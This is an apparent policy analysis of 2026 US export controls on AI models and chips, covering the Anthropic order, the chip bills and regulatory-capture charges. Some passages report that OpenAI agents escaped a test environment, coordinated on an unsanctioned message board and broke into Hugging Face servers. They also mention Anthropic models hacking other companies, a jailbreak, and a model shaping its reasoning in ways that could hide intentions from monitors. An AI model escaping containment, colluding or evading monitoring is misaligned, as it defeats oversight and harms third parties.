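Critics on the left and the right think the choice isn't real. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one because the order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every later model. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary preapproval system. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, warned that any future administration could use the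 June order against any developer without proof of harm.

Joseph Hoefer, who had asked in June whether the order set a precedent, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that it "could turn out to be a one-off". He seems to have been right so far about export controls, since the government is not known to have imposed one on any other developer's model. But it has continued to decide who gets new models first.

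There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy. Semafor's *View* argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the review mainly gives the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. De Mooy accepts that governments may review such models before release but objects to the hidden threshold. Export rules have long included published limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while officials kept their testing methods secret. An AI developer has to ask officials whether its model is covered, whereas a chipmaker can calculate a chip's TPP before deciding whether to build it. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, calling the process "almost vibes-based."

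"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI postponed a planned launch until officials agreed to it. Whether the term also describes the framework depends on what the government would do to a developer that declined to take part, and no developer is known to have declined. The distinction between a licence and a request still matters legally, because a company can challenge the refusal of a licence in court but has very little to challenge if it agreed to a request.

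### Which later events led to export controls?

No later event is known to have led to one, even though some were more alarming than the Fable jailbreak. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in and why its safeguards had failed. Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

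Anthropic also confirmed that its models had hacked into other companies on three occasions, Forlini reported. Protect Democracy set out the government's main actions on frontier models since June in its September lawsuit, but mentioned no export control in response to any of these incidents. OpenAI had released its next model, Astra, by the time Semafor reported that month on calls to publish the framework. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, a successor to one of the restricted models, also without any publicly known export control.

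One likely reason is that export controls would not have prevented the break-in. They would have barred foreign customers from the models, but OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests.

Lutnick had kept the right to restore the controls, and officials who mainly wanted to punish Anthropic could have used its hacking incidents as a reason to do so. There is no sign that they did. This weakens the case that the June order was retaliation, although officials may have been on better terms with the company by then.

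The cryptography discoveries late in the year drew a different response. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way to attack these methods. Independent reviewers concluded that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's systems this way would have at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government.

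Two days later, three federal agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems and said the threat was not "immediate and widespread" (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). They called for faster upgrades to digital security, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies publicly backed the guidance (WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*). Hours before the lattice papers came out, two House Democrats had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*).

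None of these accounts mentions officials considering export controls. Officials had little to restrict in the lattice case, because the model was not on sale and the export rules exempt most published research.

| Event in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who raised the danger | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | Anthropic | Meetings and tests, then an executive order |
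| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | The public, including foreigners | Amazon | Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6, June | Nobody outside a limited preview | OpenAI, in a preview for officials | Asked OpenAI to limit the release |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI, in internal tests | OpenAI and outside evaluators, in published reports | No known export control |
| Lattice results, November | Anthropic, internally | Anthropic | No known export control |

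Neither a frightening announcement in April nor an actual break-in in July was enough to trigger an export control. GPT-5.6 had hacking abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's, but a request was enough because OpenAI agreed to it. In the Fable case, foreigners could already use the model, another company had reported a hole in its safeguards, and officials believed that Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. With only one known case of an export control, we can't tell which of these conditions was necessary. There may also be other cases, since the government does not publish is-informed letters.

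### Have developers become less open?

If the government punishes a company that has warned about its own model, other companies have a reason to say less. Developers might drop alarming test results from their publications or describe them more mildly.

There is little sign so far that developers have stopped publishing bad news. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol shaped its written reasoning as instructed 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 at the same length of reasoning (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The increase is unfavourable because a model that does this well could hide its intentions from people monitoring it. OpenAI published the result while waiting for permission to launch the model widely, when it had good reason to avoid alarming anyone. However, the result did not concern hacking, which worried officials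 most.

OpenAI's announcement was reassuring about hacking. The company stressed the benefits to defenders and reported that Sol had not reached its "critical" level of risk. This could be the caution that critics predicted, or an accurate description of the model. To find out which, someone would need to compare OpenAI's internal results with what it published, ideally for models from before and after June.

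The incident reports are weaker evidence of candour than they look, because OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers and OpenAI could hardly have kept that quiet. But it did not have to publish 37 pages about the incident or let outsiders read the transcripts. Anthropic kept disclosing its own incidents, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* links to a report of a fourth incident. Anthropic also continued to publish what its models could do to encryption. In July, before the lattice papers, it had reported improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a standard cipher.

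If companies have held back other findings, the public wouldn't know. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks companies' voluntary reports are not enough and wants mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

Companies also have a reason to report earlier, at least to the government, because officials can then object before anyone depends on the model. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch and waited 13 days for a wide release, but it never had to withdraw a model from paying customers. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July. Early access doesn't guarantee that a model will escape an order, since the government helped test Fable's safeguards before release and restricted it anyway.

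This incentive encourages companies to tell officials rather than the public. In July the White House set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies share information about software flaws with the government, but did not name the participants. The companies' discoveries about encryption in current use also reached the agencies, but the public did not learn which systems were affected. Some of this secrecy would probably have happened without the June order, because there are good reasons to keep an unpatched flaw secret.

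The government has become less open. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Trump's executive order. Those reports had let outsiders check developers' claims. Without the reports, the public has to rely more on the developers, while officials learn more in private.

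The framework may make this worse. If a model counts as covered partly because it poses national security risks, a developer that plays down those risks might avoid a 30-day review. The classified tests should limit this, provided officials test models that developers say aren't dangerous.

### How Europe and Britain reacted

Some foreign politicians drew a lesson about depending on foreign technology, which had little to do with jailbreaks. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president in 2027, said a country that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying out. Bracy quotes both in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.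 Fable had been on sale for only three days, so those trials can't have got far, but the point about dependence doesn't rest on their progress.

The shutdown strengthened a policy that Europe was already pursuing. Earlier in June, before Lutnick sent his letter, the European Commission had proposed measures to build up Europe's own chips, AI and cloud computing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited Mythos and Fable as an example of what can happen when a country relies too heavily on certain models.

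The order also undercut Trump's programme for selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, the former Trump official, told Axios that Washington's willingness to cut off foreign users abruptly showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Customers who fear another shutdown might keep a Chinese open model in reserve, since nobody else can switch off a copy they run themselves. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought that such models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider.

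Foreign governments still don't know how the new framework applies to them. One unknown Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* is whether American developers may share a model with these governments while it is under review.

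## Why did Washington move to tighten chip controls in late 2026?

The US government tightened its controls on chips in the autumn of 2026, though it is not known to have put another model under export control. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill.

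Developers were warning loudly about AI that autumn, and OpenAI backed all three bills, but the warnings were not the only possible reason for the rule. It came out 18 days after The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and 13 days after an election that gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January.

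### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies rented advanced AI chips because they couldn't buy them. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there could sell computing time to customers in China, apparently without breaking any American rule.

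Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Those companies are ones with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

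Customers usually buy Nvidia's H100s in servers of eight, so 95 servers would exceed the limit. So would 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice this much computing power every year without a licence.

The threshold is also low compared with what it takes to train a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about two years to train GPT-4. Officials were therefore not singling out the giant training runs that developers warn about. They may have chosen a low figure to stop Chinese companies from spreading their work over many sites, since BIS also combines the computing power of data centres that operate as one.

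Exporters selling to a data centre must obtain its own checks on who its clients are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows the chips need a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that data centre operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case and may approve some.

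The rule has two notable gaps. A data centre doesn't need a licence if it provides these companies only with systems that recommend products or content, and reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported, so a Chinese company may be able to rent chips in Virginia that it couldn't rent in Malaysia. That would be odd if officials were worried only about what the finished model could do, though export law gives BIS little power over a purely domestic service.

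The second main part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also made it harder for Chinese firms to have chips of their own design manufactured abroad.

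The legal basis is shaky. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change that, but acted without waiting for Congress to pass it. BIS now maintains that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 whenever a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told violators to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to do all this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

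### Who wanted the rule, and the reasons they gave

BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule in this way, according to *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, a UA.News summary of a South China Morning Post story.

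The same story describes a public dispute between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspected it of diverting some to China. Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Trump said Lutnick may have held back to avoid a confrontation with China.

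If Trump was right, the administration's talks with China had been delaying controls. That could explain why the government acted late, but not why it acted in November. The rule gave Beijing something new to object to, and Washington announced no Chinese concession in connection with it.

BIS announced that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In a passage of the rule quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS described the aim as stopping "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power to threaten US security. In another passage, quoted by Johnson, BIS wrote that it wanted to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train "advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence).

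This last reason is the closest to the developers' concerns, because it is about models rather than missiles or supercomputers. But BIS was already worried in 2023 about Chinese companies training frontier models, and its concern was who trained the model. Johnson connects the restrictions with growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, but doesn't attribute that concern to any official. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), where he spoke of loopholes and America's lead in the AI race.

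One possible link to Anthropic's warnings is Bessent, who had led the government's response to Mythos in the spring and joined the June calls with Dario Amodei. One of the two bodies behind the rule had therefore heard more from Anthropic than most of Washington had, so the warnings pass the hoop test. But the Treasury's dispute with Commerce over Megaspeed could explain the Treasury's part in the rule just as well, and no published account describes Bessent or the council citing Mythos, or any other developer's model, while working on the rule.

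### Did the scandal produce the rule?

The Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang acknowledged on 8 November that he had had an affair with her, and he resigned four days later, after a further report about his conduct. They write that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its directors. Jensen Huang says he never believed that she was a spy, and the Chinese government denies that she was one.

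The scandal also drew attention to how Commerce had handled Megaspeed. Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The AI OVERWATCH Act goes into the defence bill |
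| September | Nvidia and AMD lobby against the bill's chip provisions; Amodei publishes an essay |
| 29 October | First report on Alice Huang |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 7 November | The Times reports on the Chinese companies approved to buy or assemble H200s |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns |
| 16 November | BIS issues the rule |
| 19 November | A House committee releases the chip licensing records |
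| 23 November | Jensen Huang returns; BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes another essay |
| 3 December | The last committee chair needed approves adding the three bills |

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That fits its timing, but officials are unlikely to have written all 132 pages in 18 days. The National Law Review described the rule as "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster wrote that people had generally expected some of its provisions. BIS had asked the public about rented computing power in 2023, and the House had voted in January 2026 to let BIS regulate it.

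Much of the rule also has no obvious connection with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The rule includes a licence requirement for Brazil and new limits on where Chinese firms can have their chips made. BIS responded to the scandal itself more narrowly, by adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November.

Most likely, officials had been working on the rule for some time and the scandal weakened those who were holding it up. Lutnick was facing criticism over Megaspeed, and House Democrats had opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced him. Blocking a rule against chip diversion would have looked bad for Commerce at that point. A draft from before 29 October would help settle the matter, but none has surfaced.

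Trump still supported selling some chips to China after the scandal. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that on the day BIS issued the rule, he said that "selling the other chips is a good thing", apparently meaning chips less advanced than the controlled ones. The government could still license sales of the H200.

### The three bills

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have treated sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. By December the bill had become a direct ban on selling chips of the Blackwell generation or better to China. It also had provisions against remote access, which would give part of the November rule a firmer legal basis.

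Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, describe a draft circulated in November that would ban the sales permanently. Eastland, reporting after the last committee chair had agreed to the text, says the ban would last "at least 18 months". Eastland's account is probably the better guide to the final bill, since its sources knew about the finished negotiations. Lawmakers may have shortened the ban, or 18 months may be the minimum before it can be lifted. Negotiators had not released the text by 4 December, and neither chamber had voted on it.

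The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock of those chips. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can locate chips for government audits.

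The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies if necessary. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The negotiators replaced that ban with a licence requirement, a small win for the equipment makers.

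All three bills are older than the scandal. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) that December, the month Trump announced the H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026. The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) came after the AI OVERWATCH Act, since the House numbers its bills in order. Eastland confirms that all three had been in progress for months.

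Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, dates the AI OVERWATCH Act's inclusion in the defence bill to July. The article appeared on an obscure website, but it was published on 30 September, a month before the scandal became public. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. Both counts show a close vote, unlike the committee's vote on the chip bill.

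The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY 2027 defense bill on 12 June by 18 votes to 9 (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). The bill stalled in the full Senate on 14 July, when Democrats blocked the start of debate because of its size and Trump's military actions involving Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's. The party leaders and a few committee chairs therefore settled the final text in private. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Jensen Huang on 3 December.

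### What the developers did

Amodei published essays in September and on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published an essay that autumn. OpenAI also supported all three bills.

The timing of these essays limits what they could have changed. The September essay came two months after the AI OVERWATCH Act had gone into the defence bill. It could have helped keep the Act in the bill while Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften it. The second essay came two weeks after the rule. By then, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had both backed chip restrictions in the final bill, so the essay could have affected little beyond the last few days of negotiation.

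OpenAI's support is more interesting because it was partly new. In March 2025 the company mostly asked the White House for help winning customers abroad, while Anthropic pressed for tighter limits on chips for China. By late 2026 legislators could cite both companies, which made it harder to dismiss chip controls as one company's cause. But their support is advocacy, and it doesn't show that anyone acted on a warning.

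Some legislators disliked the tone of the developers' warnings, including Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, who complained of alarmism. His remark shows that the warnings were reaching Congress, and that they put off at least one member of the party that then controlled both chambers.

Warnings had a better chance to matter earlier, between January and July 2026, when the AI OVERWATCH Act went from a House committee into the defence bill. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the middle of that period, which may have persuaded some members that China should not get the chips to build something similar. But the committee had approved the bill overwhelmingly before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had heard of Mythos, so the bill's supporters hardly needed another reason. A floor speech or committee report from that summer that relied on Anthropic's tests would be real evidence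 that the announcement had influence, but the accounts of the bill's progress mention none.

Congress also had a bill much closer to developers' warnings, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that would require developers to report more safety incidents and disclose when AI systems were helping to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that in November its Democratic sponsor was still reworking it and its Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. If fear of dangerous models had been driving Congress that autumn, this bill would probably have moved at least as fast as a ban on selling Blackwells to China.

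### Why these bills advanced when the Gain AI Act had failed

A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, had persuaded negotiators to drop the Gain AI Act at the same stage. It tried again in 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren was already complaining about the company's influence in September.

By December Nvidia was in a much weaker position because Huang, who had been its most effective lobbyist, was now answering questions about smuggled chips. On 1 December, after nearly 12 hours of private questioning under oath, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks. He maintained that the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

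The policy argument had hardly changed. Huang told the same committee, as he had been saying for years, that keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against the bills and thinks it still holds despite his fall. Republican leaders who had stayed quiet about the H200 sales now called new limits highly probable, although nobody had refuted Huang. This suggests they were reacting to the scandal, and perhaps to better evidence of smuggling, rather than to a new view of what AI models could do.

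Revelations about export licences were a further reason to tighten controls. The Times reported on 7 November that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies, including some tied to blacklisted firms or military suppliers, to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Records released on 19 November showed that Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

On 2 December four members of Congress questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. He said Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the draft licence conditions, and that he had then explained their views to American agencies on a call. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result. The department replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with applicants. The licensing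 records and Teter's testimony came too late to affect the November rule, but in time for the final decisions on the bills.

The election also gave some Republicans a reason to act in December. Democrats would hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and they had promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration. Republicans who expected a Democratic Congress to restrict chip sales anyway could get better terms by acting before it convened. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That may have made AI more urgent for both parties, but voters who were angry about data centres near their homes were not asking for export controls.

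The bills also required less of Trump than their opponents' lobbying might suggest. He had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, so the AI OVERWATCH Act would mostly turn his own policy into law. It would mainly stop him from trading the chips away later. Nvidia also had less to lose, because it had already stopped shipping H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there. The Gain AI Act, by contrast, would have restricted sales it still hoped to make.

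Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to accept almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending and money for the war with Iran. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes him and Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%, and expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. Steinhauser gave that estimate before the news of Scott's approval, which greatly improved the bills' chances.

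## Do the companies that warn gain from the controls they ask for?

American AI developers stood to gain from the November 2026 rule on rented chips almost at once. Asian data centres began approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 later in November, according to figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). For a developer that rents 10,000 of these chips around the clock, the yearly saving would be:

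$0.53 × 8,760 hours × 10,000 chips ≈ $46 million

The rule may not explain the whole fall, since rental prices also change for other reasons.

Chinese competitors expected delays. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models, but that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might have to postpone its next flagship model to 2027. Anthropic had been asking for tighter limits on China's access to chips since early 2025, so it was benefiting commercially from a policy it had supported on security grounds.

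### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was complaining about state AI laws, not export controls. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

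But the argument extends easily to export controls. Anthropic spends heavily on training closed models and sells access to them, while several Chinese developers give away models that are nearly as good. Chip controls delay those competitors, and limits on open models would remove the free alternative. Licensing would add costs that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford more easily than a start-up. Warnings of catastrophe strengthen the case for all of these policies. They also advertise the product, because a model that could break into a bank must be very capable. Anthropic could make this strategy work without lying, just by publicising its most frightening results.

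Amodei drew more criticism in September 2026, when he wrote that his proposed measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya responded that Amodei wanted to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing said Amodei was protecting his company from Chinese open models that compete with it on cost. Both remarks appear in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that was relaying China's Global Times. Its selection of critics is hardly neutral, but Anthropic does have the commercial interest they describe.

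The charge fits chip controls much better than controls on models. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open models, as does the government's 2026 review framework, and both put the burden on closed developers such as Anthropic. The rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations also left small developers alone. These policies did nearly the opposite of what Anthropic would have wanted if it were trying to hold back open and small competitors.

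The timing of Sacks's charge was also odd, because by October 2025 the administration he worked for had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and licensed sales of the H20 to China, both against Anthropic's wishes. Anthropic may have influenced state legislatures, but it had very little influence over federal export policy. The charge that Anthropic captured regulators through fear also assumes that its warnings are influential, at least somewhere.

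Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of motives in 1983. He had joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

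In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought companies gained most from such arrangements when the public was already worried about something, as it was about alcohol.

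In Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation, "Baptists" support a rule on moral grounds and "bootleggers" support it because they profit from it. In the politics of chip controls, the Baptists include officials and members of Congress who worry about China's military. Microsoft looked more like a bootlegger when it backed the Gain AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic is harder to place because it warns about what AI could do in the wrong hands but also buys chips and competes with Chinese developers. Yandle could tell the two groups apart, but with Anthropic one has to guess how much each motive contributes to the same statement.

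In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains why a rule attracts support, not whether the rule is justified. Alcohol can ruin lives even if bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws. Similarly, Anthropic's revenue has no bearing on whether Claude can help someone make a biological weapon.

If a company would profit from an alarming statement whether or not it was true, the statement alone is weak evidence, and independent tests matter more. Security contractors' checks of Anthropic's reports of software flaws in April 2026 are better evidence than its press release, though Anthropic was paying the contractors.

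A selfish motive also doesn't settle whether a warning was influential. Officials can act on a true warning from a company that profits from it, or ignore a sincere one. They also choose among moral arguments. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who had worked in several administrations, finds that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary dramatically between administrations. This fits the history of AI controls fairly well. Biden's officials wrote about non-experts making weapons of mass destruction, while Trump's have been more receptive to arguments about American leadership and the theft of American technology.

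### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has not always avoided policies that cost it money, which is some evidence that its warnings are not only a sales strategy.

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell its products, such as China. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

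No law required Anthropic to stop selling to Chinese-controlled firms. Its decision to do so is decent evidence that its leaders believe what they say about China, since a company that was only posturing could have asked for export controls and kept the customers in the meantime. But the decision also made some commercial sense. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that Chinese-controlled firms could be compelled to help their country's intelligence services, and that they could use Anthropic's models to improve their own and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and its allies. Several of the customers Anthropic turned away were also building rival models.

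The June 2026 shutdown was a different sort of loss because Anthropic didn't choose it. Neither the company nor the government has said how much revenue was lost. Fable had been on sale for three days, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, so the direct loss may have been modest. The larger risk was to the company's planned share sale. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Kahn thought the order could make investors doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the cutting edge.

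By October Anthropic was seeking a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The shutdown evidently did no lasting damage to the company's ambitions, which weakens it as evidence that Anthropic's candour has been bad for business. The valuation doesn't show that the warnings helped the company, since investors had many other reasons to value it highly.

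Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind it. It backed a control on closed model weights, which it produces, and it wants Congress to let the government block unsafe models through a fair process. Critics can answer that a large company may welcome rules it can afford, as Yandle's theory predicts. The details of a proposal help show whether it would shield large companies from competition. A licence for every model would protect Anthropic and its largest competitors from newcomers, whereas a law that covers only the most expensive models would fall mainly on those companies and spare start-ups.

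Companies give up much less when they make voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that Trump described the deal as morally binding, with no mention of legal force.

### The complaints about distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic complained that Chinese developers were copying their models through distillation. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to copy American models by new and disguised methods (Defense One, 2026).

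Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, more than 20,000 at once in one case, so blocking a single account achieved little. Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

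| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |

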